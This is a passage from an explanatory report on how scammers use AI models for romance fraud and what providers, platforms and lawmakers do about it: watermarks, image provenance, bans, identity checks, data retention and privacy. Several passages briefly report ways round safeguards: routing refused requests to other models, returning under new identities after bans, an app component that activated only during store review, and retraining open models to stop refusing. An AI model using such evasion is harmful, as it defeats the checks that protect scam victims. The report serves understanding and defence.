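If Lin, the nurse in Chengdu, uses Claude to translate her messages to her boyfriend, they all carry the watermark. The worker who plays Elena could send Martin the same sentences with the same mark. A watermark is evidence that a machine produced the wording, which is true in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the sender is lying.

Even a perfect watermark detector would be poor at finding fraud. Suppose a dating site has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 honestly use a watermarked model to write or translate their messages. Another 100 are scammers, and 60 of those use a watermarked model. The detector would flag 5,060 people, and only about 1 in 84 would be a scammer. The site could use the watermark alongside other evidence, such as one persona on many accounts, but shouldn't ban anyone because of the watermark alone.

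The burden would fall mainly on people writing in a second language, because they have the most reason to use a model. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie calls the resulting patterns "digital accents" and concludes from 1,500 essays from an English test for non-native speakers that current watermarks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools. Similarly, a dating site could put a warning next to Lin's name that AI probably wrote her messages. Her boyfriend knows how she writes, but a new match might take the warning to mean she is a fake.

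It is less clear how much help a person can get before the mark becomes detectable. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude can mark text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Anthropic said in response to similar concerns that a few corrected words may be too few to detect. If so, a detector would usually miss someone who writes decent English and asks for corrections, but not someone who needs a full translation.

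This problem is separate from the better-known bias of AI-text detectors that have no key, which classify text by its style and can mislabel a person's own writing as machine-written. A watermark detector with a strict threshold makes that error less often, but this doesn't help Lin, because a machine did write her English.

### Marks on persona photographs

Marks on pictures are easier for a target to check. Many image generators attach a signed record of how a picture was made, using the C2PA standard (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). The record can contain more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, downloads, resizing and screenshots can all remove it. Elena's portrait has probably been through several of these by the time it reaches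 Martin.

OpenAI therefore began adding Google's SynthID to its images in May 2026. The image version of SynthID hides its signal in the picture and can survive screenshots and other changes that destroy the attached record. OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks images for both marks, so Martin could upload Elena's portrait himself.

At launch, the tool recognised only images from OpenAI. It would find nothing in a portrait from a generator that doesn't mark its images, or in photographs the scammers had stolen from a real woman. OpenAI doesn't treat a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine, and Martin shouldn't either.

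An AI mark is stronger evidence of fraud in some pictures than in others. Plenty of honest people improve their dating photos with AI, so a mark on Elena's portrait might be no more suspicious than one on Lin's translations. The network in Poipet also used ChatGPT to make pictures of passports and trading screens. If Elena sends Martin a photo of her passport to prove who she is and the tool finds a mark in it, he has a much better reason to stop paying.

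## What happens after a provider finds a scam account?

When investigators conclude that an account belongs to a scam operation, the provider can close it immediately. If the worker who plays Elena loses access to ChatGPT, Elena's messages to Martin may be clumsier that evening. But her WhatsApp number and the fake trading site still work, because the model provider controls neither. How much the ban protects Martin depends on what the provider tells other companies and how soon the worker finds another model.

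### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI's investigation of the network in Poipet began with the lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI identified and banned a coordinated group of ChatGPT accounts. It then passed information about the operation to industry partners and "relevant authorities", and took steps to make it harder for the same people to regain access. It doesn't describe those steps, name the authorities or say whether they acted.

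Companies in such cases mostly exchange indicators, which are details such as phone numbers, web domains or cryptocurrency addresses that help others recognise the same operation. Anthropic published several indicators for GTG-15001, the studio behind the fake dating apps, including its domains and the address of a server that carried its traffic. Anthropic shared others only with Apple and Google, such as the names under which the studio published its apps and the methods the studio used to pass their reviews. One component of the apps became active only while an app store was reviewing them.

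Sharing information with other companies could help Martin more than the ban does. If WhatsApp received Elena's number, it could close her account and warn the other men she was writing to. A cryptocurrency exchange that knew the scammers' wallet address could hold his transfer. OpenAI hasn't reported whether anything like this happened after the Poipet bans.

In another case, AP and C4ADS learned from scammers which software they used, and AP took its findings to OpenAI, which banned three accounts. AP doesn't say whose accounts they were, so it is unclear how disruptive the bans were. Banning a worker's own ChatGPT account would affect only that worker, whereas banning a software maker's API account could cut off translations for every customer of a program like KT. OpenAI acted on these accounts only after outsiders had interviewed scammers and analyzed their software.

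### How many come back?

OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts the Poipet network had, how long they had been active or how many of their users returned. It estimates that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but it doesn't know their total losses, so it can't calculate how much money the ban saved. In February 2025 and again that October, it had already banned scammers who appeared to work from Cambodia. The repeated bans could mean that the same people keep returning, new groups keep starting or OpenAI has become better at finding them.

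Anthropic has described two cases, both unrelated to romance fraud, in which banned users soon returned. In May 2026 it banned the operators of a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operators were back within days, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. These groups had more technical skill than most scam teams, but a scam team can buy access from the same kinds of reseller.

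A ban disrupts a scam worker more if the provider also detects the next account quickly. Suppose a worker uses a model for 60 days before each ban and needs three days to find a replacement. They are without a model less than 5% of the time. If the provider recognised each new account after six days instead, they would be without one a third of the time. Blocking new sign-ups and linking them to old accounts can therefore disrupt the worker more than the original ban.

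Measuring how a ban affects victims would take data from both OpenAI and WhatsApp. WhatsApp could compare how many people a scammer's phone numbers contacted in the weeks before and after OpenAI banned the scammer's accounts. Neither company has published such a comparison.

### Where banned scammers go

After a ban, a worker who relied on the free version of ChatGPT can open another account or try a different chatbot. An operation that buys access through a reseller may hardly notice the ban, because the reseller replaces the account. C4ADS notes that CloudSeven offers many models, so customers who lose one can easily switch to another.

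Switching between models can also be automatic. If Claude would refuse a request, the banned virus-research platform sent it to a competitor's model instead, and the platform's developers ran tests to check that such requests never reached Claude. Nobody has documented a romance scam operation switching models automatically, but the Dify service inside SCRM Champion can switch between models.

Scammers can replace the software as well. After 007TG closed, web pages that had advertised it sent visitors to a similar product called Haiwang SCRM. Chinese authorities seized Haiwang SCRM's website in late 2025.

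A ban cannot stop a scam operation from using an open-weight model on its own machines. Anthropic encountered this limit when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped further development, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local models.

No published study seems to have tested open-weight models in romance fraud itself, but indirect evidence suggests that they are good enough for most of the writing. The model that people came to trust in Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment dates from early 2025, and the best open-weight models have since surpassed it in general ability. The experiment required only short messages, and retraining can stop a model from refusing to write them. It is less clear whether open-weight models can write well enough in less common languages or keep track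 of three months of conversation, though the surrounding software stores much of that history.

Running such a model takes suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. A compound with 260 chat workers could spread that cost across all of them. A small team in a flat would probably rent the model from a hosting company, which could also ban the team. For now, the workers' continued use of ChatGPT suggests that they consider a free, familiar service worth the risk of losing an account. If providers made bans much more effective, more operations would have a reason to switch to such models, and the providers would no longer be able to monitor them.

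A ban still makes the scam harder to run. A worker who kept Elena's biography and Martin's messages in a chatbot account loses them unless there is a copy, and a reseller charges for access that used to be free. The investigation also gives the provider records that police and other companies can use. But a ban warns the operation that it is being watched, so investigators may find more accounts if they wait a week. Martin could send his $30,000 during that week. Once a provider has seen that a particular target is about to pay, the case for acting immediately is much stronger than the case for investigating further.

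### Should API customers prove who they are?

C4ADS recommends that AI developers verify customers' identities before giving them API access. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have similar "know your customer" duties. Two major providers already run such checks, but only for some uses.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for business documents, a government-issued identity card or passport, and a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail can keep the access they already have, so the check protects certain products and models, not the whole API. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks "for a few use cases" through an outside company, Persona.

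The best argument for identity checks is that they make a ban apply to a person instead of an email address. A reseller that wanted 5,000 verified accounts would need 5,000 acceptable documents and matching faces. Police would also have a name to start from. A software maker as hard to trace as KT would have trouble producing business records.

However, the checks would miss much of the known use by scammers. Many scam workers use free consumer accounts, which an API rule doesn't cover. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI's check verifies organisations, not individual users. If a genuine translation company passed the check, scammers among its customers would still be anonymous to OpenAI. Criminals can also steal a verified customer's key. Anthropic reports that attackers in one hacking case used a stolen AI key for about three weeks.

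Scam compounds have another way around identity checks that ordinary fraudsters lack. They hold workers captive and confiscate their passports, so they could force a worker to sit for the selfie. The provider would then have the real name of a trafficking victim.

Identity checks also burden honest customers. A student developer may have no passport. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports privacy advocates' concern about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of users. Checks make most sense for customers who send large volumes of chat or serve many users of their own, because one such account can supply hundreds of scam workers. There is much less reason to demand a passport from Lin, who translates messages for one boyfriend. C4ADS also suggests that makers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests, which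 could help decide whom to check.

### The Industry Accord

Eleven companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud on 16 March 2026, at a United Nations summit in Vienna. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss & Co., LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. They cover much of Martin's route from first contact to private chat, since Match Group owns Tinder and Meta owns WhatsApp, but they include no bank, telephone company or cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic is not among them, though it does share findings with other companies.

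The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) commits its signatories to ban scams in their terms of use, look for them where there are "actionable signals", and give users a clear way to report them. Signatories also agree to offer police a reporting channel and share information through bodies such as the Global Signal Exchange. On identity, they agree only to promote checks that are "risk-based" and "proportionate". Payment services should put more obstacles in the way of a transfer than messaging services do for a chat.

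The Accord's commitments are voluntary, with no deadlines, numerical targets or penalties, and signatories don't have to publish what they have done. The Accord also asks governments for "Good Samaritan" protection from liability for companies that act in good faith against scams. This would make it safer for OpenAI to give WhatsApp a suspected scammer's phone number. But if lawmakers drafted the protection too broadly, it could leave Lin without a remedy when a mistaken tip closed her accounts on several services.

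The signatories mainly expect to share information more regularly. iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026) reports that Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's anti-fraud lead, said companies had previously exchanged information during particular investigations. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, Jack Stubbs, also expected information sharing to be one of the biggest gains. Days before the summit, OpenAI and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international association, had launched Scam.org. The site offers victims help in more than 50 languages and lets them report scam details for the alliance to pass on to companies and perhaps police.

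It is hard to tell what the Accord has caused. The Poipet case shows two signatories cooperating, but OpenAI doesn't link the WhatsApp lead to the Accord, and the two companies had found related scam activity in Cambodia a year before anyone signed it. ケータイ Watch's *GoogleやOpenAI参画の「JASA」設立、8月より詐欺情報共有へ* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI's Japanese branch and others joined a new Japanese alliance for sharing information about scams in August 2026. The alliance fits the Accord's aims, but it might have formed without the Accord.

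### Whom the law makes responsible

The UK, the EU, Australia and Singapore back their scam rules with financial penalties. Their main rules apply to companies that move money, carry messages or publish what users post.

| Place | Who has duties | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Banks and payment firms; social media and search services | Reimburse many victims of fraudulent bank transfers within the country; act against fraudulent content under the Online Safety Act |
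| European Union | Online platforms | Act on reports of illegal content, including scams, under the Digital Services Act |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and respond to them |
| Singapore | Banks and telecoms companies; online services | Cover certain phishing losses after failing set duties; block scam accounts or content when the authorities order it |

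Several of these rules would do little for Martin even as a bank customer. The British reimbursement scheme doesn't cover payments in cryptocurrency, and Singapore's loss-sharing scheme covers phishing but not romance or investment scams. The EU is extending responsibility to platforms. Under payment rules its negotiators agreed on in November 2025, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up can be required to reimburse a bank that has refunded the victim.

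Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is the broadest of the four. Most of its duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, reports that penalties can reach A$50 million per contravention and that victims can sue. The government has also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000. Martin lost far more, so his claim would need a full investigation.

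Australia's draft list of digital platforms named social media, search engines and instant messaging, according to Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). A model provider doesn't fit these categories when it only supplies the words that a worker pastes into a chat, though it might come under some of the rules through another product, such as a search service. The EU's AI Act applies to model providers and prohibits AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. But C4ADS notes that the Act doesn't explicitly address cybercrime or prohibit the tools scammers use.

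The law is less settled in the United States. Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* (2026) argues that consumer protection law may already require AI companies to take reasonable steps against misuse, but calls the law ambiguous and enforcement rare. Some authorities have also interpreted Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what others post, as covering makers of AI tools. Consumer Reports wants Congress to create specific duties, such as monitoring for misuse and answering fraud reports by a deadline. A company would then be liable for neglecting its own duty rather than for the scammer's words, so Section 230 might not apply.

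Consumer Reports also supports the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act* (2026). That bill is about fraudulent advertisements on online platforms, so it wouldn't cover Elena's messages.

American officials have meanwhile relied on cooperation. In May 2026, the Scam Center Strike Force, which a federal prosecutor had set up the previous November, joined companies including Google, Meta and SpaceX in an operation that disrupted malicious internet traffic and over 1.4 million accounts on email and social media services, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions* (2026). *U.S., UK Ink Cyber Scam Center MoU* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the Strike Force and its British counterparts agreed to investigate common targets in parallel and discuss which country should bring each case.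 Voluntary cooperation can therefore close many accounts, though the number of accounts doesn't measure how many scammers soon returned.

### Does enabling fraud cost a company anything?

Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told AP that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero." He argued that companies could identify much of the abuse but had no reason to spend money on it. OpenAI and Google replied that they have robust programmes to disrupt scammers. Internet carriers whose networks served the compounds said they can't see the content they carry.

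Meinrath's "zero" is an exaggeration for model providers. They pay investigators, bad publicity can hurt them, and scammers on free accounts use computing power without paying for it. A provider also gains less from a scammer than an advertising platform does. Meta projected in internal documents that 10% of its annual revenue would come from advertisements for scams and illegal products, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Consumer Reports. Meinrath's claim is much more accurate about legal liability, since no American rule clearly makes OpenAI pay any of Martin's loss.

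Liability would change how sure a provider needs to be before it bans someone. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the provider C and failing to ban a scammer costs it L. A provider that considered only its own costs would ban an account when the probability that its owner is a scammer is above C / (C + L).

| Cost of a wrongful ban (C) | Cost of a missed scammer (L) | Ban when the probability is above |
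|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | 95% |
| $100 | $100 | 50% |
| $100 | $900 | 10% |

These amounts are invented, but Meta also required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser for fraud, according to the Reuters investigation. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 47% of those that showed both warning signs belonged to scammers. A provider with the costs in the top row would ban none of the accounts with both signs, while a provider with the costs in the bottom row would ban them all, even though most belonged to innocent people.

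A law that penalised providers only for missing scammers would therefore push them towards banning people like Lin. Requiring providers to investigate reports, keep evidence and hear appeals would carry less of that risk than making them pay for every loss.

### When the account holder is a captive

The person using a banned account may be a victim of a different crime. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who posed as Ella, worked while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks, according to AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). A worker in his position who loses a translation tool still has a quota to meet. The provider should therefore do more than close the account, though it still needs to close it because Martin would otherwise lose his savings.

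Some of the Poipet accounts contained possible evidence of forced labour. Besides records of debts and talk of detention, OpenAI found conversations about whether trafficked people could face criminal charges for the scams. The Record's *OpenAI* adds that the network aimed its false job advertisements at people in India. Records from these accounts could help prosecutors show who gave the orders and help a worker show that he had no choice. Any that mention a building or a date could also help rescuers.

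A provider that deletes logs after 30 days could destroy this evidence unless its investigators preserve it when they ban the account. Giving police a list of "scammers" with names and login details could lead to the arrest of the people with the least power in the compound, especially if their confiscated passports were used to pass an identity check. A report that includes the signs of coercion gives police a reason to look for the managers and to treat the worker as a possible victim. The Industry Accord doesn't mention trafficked workers.

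Contacting the worker directly would be risky. A provider could replace the usual ban notice with the number of an anti-trafficking hotline, but a supervisor who saw the number in one of CloudSeven's screenshots might assume the worker had asked for help.

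## What do these measures cost in privacy, and are there less intrusive ways?

To find the worker who plays Elena, a provider has to check a huge number of conversations that have nothing to do with fraud. Many of them are very private, and some involve people who have never used the provider's service.

### Whose messages does a provider check?

A check designed to catch the worker's messages to Martin will also examine Lin's messages to her boyfriend. After a year, Lin's account may contain messages about quarrels, illnesses and sex. It also contains replies from her boyfriend, who, unlike Lin, never accepted the provider's terms.

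Martin is in a similar position if the worker pastes his messages into ChatGPT. The provider may then have a record of his bedtime, the size of his savings and news of his daughter's exam. He can't ask the provider to delete it because he doesn't know the worker's account exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network whose members pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT.

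Trafficked workers can appear in these records too. The scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places may have given OpenAI a list of where its workers slept. Such a list could help rescuers find them, but police who treat everyone in the building as a scammer could also use it.

Business customers have a different worry, because they have often promised others confidentiality. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, and many in regulated industries found it hard to use a model if its provider stored their data. Some would have to notify all their own customers of the change. Others work under rules that limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports.

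| Measure | Data it needs | Who sees the data | How long the provider needs it | What a false positive can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message scanning | One message or exchange | Software | Seconds, apart from the score | Block a reply or trigger further checks |
| Conversation scoring | The whole chat or a running summary | Software | Weeks or months | Mark a whole relationship as suspicious |
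| Grouping across accounts | Text or descriptions from many users, with login and payment records | Software, then analysts | Long enough to compare accounts | Link an innocent person to a criminal group |
| Human review | The flagged chat and related activity | Employees or contractors | Until the case and any appeal end | Let a stranger read private messages |
| Identity checks | Identity documents and a selfie | The provider or a checking company | As long as it wants to recognise a banned person | Lock out an honest customer |
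| Watermark detection | The text of the messages | Whoever runs the detector | Only during the check | Make an honest writer look like a fake |
| Police referral | The chat and the user's identity | Police and possibly courts | Until the authorities no longer need it | Lead to a police visit or an arrest |

A single mistake can pass through several of these measures. If scanning software wrongly flags one of Lin's messages and nothing follows, she won't notice. If the flag leads to a review, an employee reads about her relationship. If the employee repeats the software's mistake, Lin may lose her account.

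### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both remove a consumer's deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for suspected abuse. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, allows the company to keep banned content and accounts longer, with no stated maximum. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) had the same rule in May.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may also keep copies without their identifying details for up to five years.

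The two-year limit applies when Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, so a false positive alone can extend storage from 30 days to two years. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the classifier flagged almost 10,000 innocent people. Under the seven-year limit, Anthropic could delete the text after two years and keep the score for five more. If Lin's score was wrong, it could then stay on record when nobody could check it against the chat.

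According to a help page from October 2025, Anthropic may also use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, regardless of the choice users make about ordinary training. This could make the classifiers better at telling couples from scammers, but only if someone corrects the wrong labels first.

The companies describe human review in less detail. OpenAI's privacy policies allow it to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud and other misuse. But in September 2025, OpenAI wrote that "the most critical risks" might go to human reviewers, and gave threats to life, plans to harm others and massive cyberattacks as examples. It didn't mention fraud there, although its scam investigations show that its staff read scammers' chats. The list may not have been complete, but a user who relied on it wouldn't expect an employee to read a flirtatious translation. OpenAI promises "privacy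 safeguards" and "clear review processes" in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November.

Under its 2025 rules for the Gemini app, Google deleted saved chats after 18 months by default. Users could choose a shorter or longer period or turn saving off, in which case Google kept new chats for up to 72 hours. Human reviewers, including contractors, read a sample of saved chats. Google disconnected these from users' accounts but kept them for up to three years, even if users deleted the originals. Google could therefore keep an innocent user's chat for years without anyone having suspected a violation.

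### Who can buy zero data retention?

Zero data retention protects privacy better than any of these rules, because the provider has no stored text for an employee to read, a hacker to steal or a court to demand. But The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI has never offered it on the Free, Plus, Go or Pro versions of ChatGPT. A bank can get it for its customer letters, but the closest Lin can come for her love letters is a temporary chat, which OpenAI deletes within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep it.

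Large customers also have more power to change the rules. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement for its strongest models, overriding zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. In August, OpenAI announced that it could monitor its most advanced models for misuse without keeping business customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic was "backing away" from its requirement after complaints from businesses (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026).

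Anthropic still has a default minimum retention period of 30 days for its *Covered Models*, which include models released in November. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the generally available models with zero data retention, until they move to the new system that stores the data in their own cloud. Anthropic can withdraw this option if someone misuses it.

American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible cases and has people review them, even if the customer has a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI mentions no such exception for suspected fraud.

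### When police ask, and when the provider calls them

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026), American police need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the text of a chat. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for other information about a user. OpenAI can hand over information without either in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. That might cover a beating in the room where the worker types, but it wouldn't cover the loss of Martin's savings.

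OpenAI normally notifies the user before it hands over the data, unless the law forbids a notice or one would be dangerous or counterproductive. In a scam compound, the notice could go to a supervisor. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they obtain a warrant, and can extend this by another 90 days. They have to ask before OpenAI deletes the data, which is difficult when a victim takes months to realise what has happened.

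These limits apply when the police approach OpenAI. The privacy policies also let OpenAI approach the police or other companies to detect or prevent fraud, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its rules or the law. Lin therefore has clearer protection against a police request than against a mistaken report from OpenAI.

The criteria OpenAI has explained for reporting users to the police concern violence. In June 2025, its software flagged an account, and staff banned the user after a review. They didn't contact the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. The user later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, in which eight people died. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since loosened its criteria and would now report that account. She also disclosed that the shooter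 had opened a second account after the ban.

OpenAI had defended a high threshold by arguing that unannounced police visits could distress young people, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a highly critical account by an American law firm. With a lower threshold, the company will miss fewer dangerous people but send the police to more innocent ones, and both kinds of error are serious. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without figures for earlier quarters or for mistaken reports, that number can't show whether the new threshold is better. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

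Anthropic also reports some users to the authorities. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases in six weeks of Anthropic reporting a user, and objects that it has published no threshold for either. Anthropic shares findings from its misuse investigations with authorities "where appropriate", but that phrase leaves unclear how strong the evidence of fraud has to be.

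### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can make a provider keep chats that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI opposed the order, and told users that it was storing the data under a separate legal hold and would not automatically share it with the newspaper. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs for them.

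The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the newspaper had identified.

In November 2025, the court also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and removing names protects them only partly, because anyone who knows a nurse in Chengdu with a boyfriend in Ohio might still recognise the couple from their chats.

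The case also had nothing to do with fraud. It matters for scam detection because a provider that stores romantic chats only to look for scammers can't promise that nobody will ever use them for another purpose.

### What European law asks of a scan for fraud

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Under its European policy, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" when no specific law obliges it to monitor for fraud. This basis applies only if the company has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it.

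Fraud prevention easily meets the first condition, since the GDPR lists it as an example. It is harder to show that the provider needs the data. A provider that could find the same scammers from login and payment records would struggle to justify analysing everyone's romantic messages. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, and the chance that an old chat might help expose a scammer is a weak reason to keep them all.

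Romantic chats raise a further difficulty because the GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life and sexual orientation. A legitimate interest isn't enough to use it, and the company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. A provider could ask Lin for consent, but it has no contact with her boyfriend or with Martin, whose remark about his knee is arguably health information. It is unsettled how strictly these rules apply to software that scans every chat for fraud and picks up such details only incidentally.

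The GDPR lets users object to monitoring that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, though the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and often gives people the right to human review. Losing a free chatbot account may not be serious enough, but a translator who loses the account she uses for work has a stronger case. Human review is the fairest procedure for her, but it is also one of the most intrusive, because someone has to read her chats to correct the mistake.

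The GDPR may not cover Martin's messages even if he lives in Germany. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company for users elsewhere. So the worker in Cambodia is a customer of the American company, and Martin isn't a customer of either. The GDPR does cover some companies outside the EU that serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, but it isn't obvious that storing a message pasted in from Cambodia counts as doing either.

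### Thirty days or three months?

Anthropic most clearly advocates keeping data for some time, so that a provider can connect misuse spread across sessions and accounts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, explains in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information from that period.

Romance baiting is an even better argument for long retention than the cyberattacks companies usually discuss, because Elena's first question about savings comes months before her investment pitch. Logs kept for 90 days might include both. A long history can also clear an innocent person. A reviewer may suspect Lin after reading only her last few messages, but the whole year's messages show that she has one boyfriend and has never recommended an investment.

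OpenAI, by contrast, argued in its September 2025 statement that people increasingly bring sensitive questions and private concerns to AI, and that these conversations deserve legal protection similar to professional privilege. In August 2026 it added that compulsory retention conflicts with many businesses' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. The example with 100 scammers among a million accounts supports the privacy concern, because the provider would store the histories of 9,999 other people for every scammer's. Keeping them for 90 days instead of 30 would triple the amount that a thief or a court could obtain.

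Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, since they compete for the same business customers. Gogia thinks they disagree less about privacy than about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case details and the provider to hold only an alert. In his view, zero data retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer. OpenAI's version of this arrangement began to reach customers on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

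A longer retention limit for everyone would add little evidence about most known romance scammers, because they use consumer accounts, where chats normally remain until the user deletes them. It would mainly affect API traffic and scammers who clear their chats regularly. A provider could instead keep three months of text only for accounts with two independent warning signs, which in the earlier example meant about 95 accounts out of a million. It would lose the early history of accounts that showed these signs late, and it would miss scammers who never showed both. But it would keep almost everyone else's chats no longer than it does now.

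Providers could also store a short list of events, such as "asked about savings" and "recommended a trading site", and delete the messages. The list would reveal much less than the chat if it leaked, but it would be harder to challenge. If the software mistook Lin's question about the price of a flight for a question about savings, nobody could check the original.

### A warning on Martin's phone

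Martin's phone receives Elena's messages in order, whichever model wrote them. It may also contain the trading app, his bank's app and the message about 30% tax. Software on the phone could therefore detect when the conversation moves from romance to money, which a model provider often misses, and no company would have to store anyone's chats.

Google introduced this kind of check in Google Messages, its texting app for Android phones, in March 2025. A model on the phone looks for patterns typical of scams, including conversations that begin harmlessly and become dangerous later. If it finds one, the user gets a warning and can dismiss it or block and report the sender. The messages stay on the phone unless the user makes a report, which sends the sender's details and the recent messages to Google and the phone company. Users can turn the feature off.

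This suits the Hook stage because it might catch the first text about Biscuit's vet appointment, but it is much less likely to catch the investment pitch. Google checks only conversations with numbers that aren't in the user's contacts, so the protection ends when Martin saves Elena's number. It also ends when they move to WhatsApp, because Google Messages no longer receives the conversation.

A detector for the later stages would have to run inside the encrypted messaging app or have access to several apps at once. In October 2025, Meta announced a test of warnings in Messenger for suspicious messages from new contacts. Users who receive a warning can choose to submit recent messages for an AI review, but Meta then receives messages that encryption would otherwise have kept from it.

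A detector on the target's side has an easier task than a provider's, because it can wait until a stranger the target has never met recommends an investment. Suppose that half of the strangers who do this are scammers. Even if honest talk about investments led the classifier from the earlier example to flag 20% of the innocent strangers instead of 1%, more than 80% of its warnings would be correct. Martin can also ignore a mistaken warning, so it would do less damage than a mistaken ban would do to Lin.

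The main privacy problem is that software reads everything the detector covers, including messages from honest friends who never agreed to it. Keeping the results on the phone limits the harm, but an update could change what the software looks for or whom it informs. Harold Abelson and other security researchers warned in 2021 that governments could press companies to extend scanning on people's devices from one kind of content to others. Their main concern was software that reports its findings to someone else. A detector that never informs anyone but the phone's owner is much less intrusive.

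A detector on the phone may also be less accurate than one on a provider's servers, because a phone can run only a small model, and some small models are poor at recognising scams. Scammers can buy the same phone and reword their messages until no warning appears. They can also prepare the target for the warning. If Elena tells Martin that banks and phone companies hate cryptocurrency and will try to frighten him, the warning may seem to prove her right.

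### Asking a chatbot about Elena

Martin can also paste Elena's latest messages into ChatGPT himself and ask whether she is deceiving him. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had evidence of people using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. It estimated that people use ChatGPT this way up to three times as often as they use it for scams.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check that estimate. The company didn't explain how it recognised either kind of use, or whether it counted messages, conversations or people. The unit matters because one worker who translates 50 messages a day for each of 20 targets produces 1,000 exchanges a day, while a person who asks about a suspicious text may produce one. "Up to" also means that three is the highest value in a range, and OpenAI didn't give the lowest.

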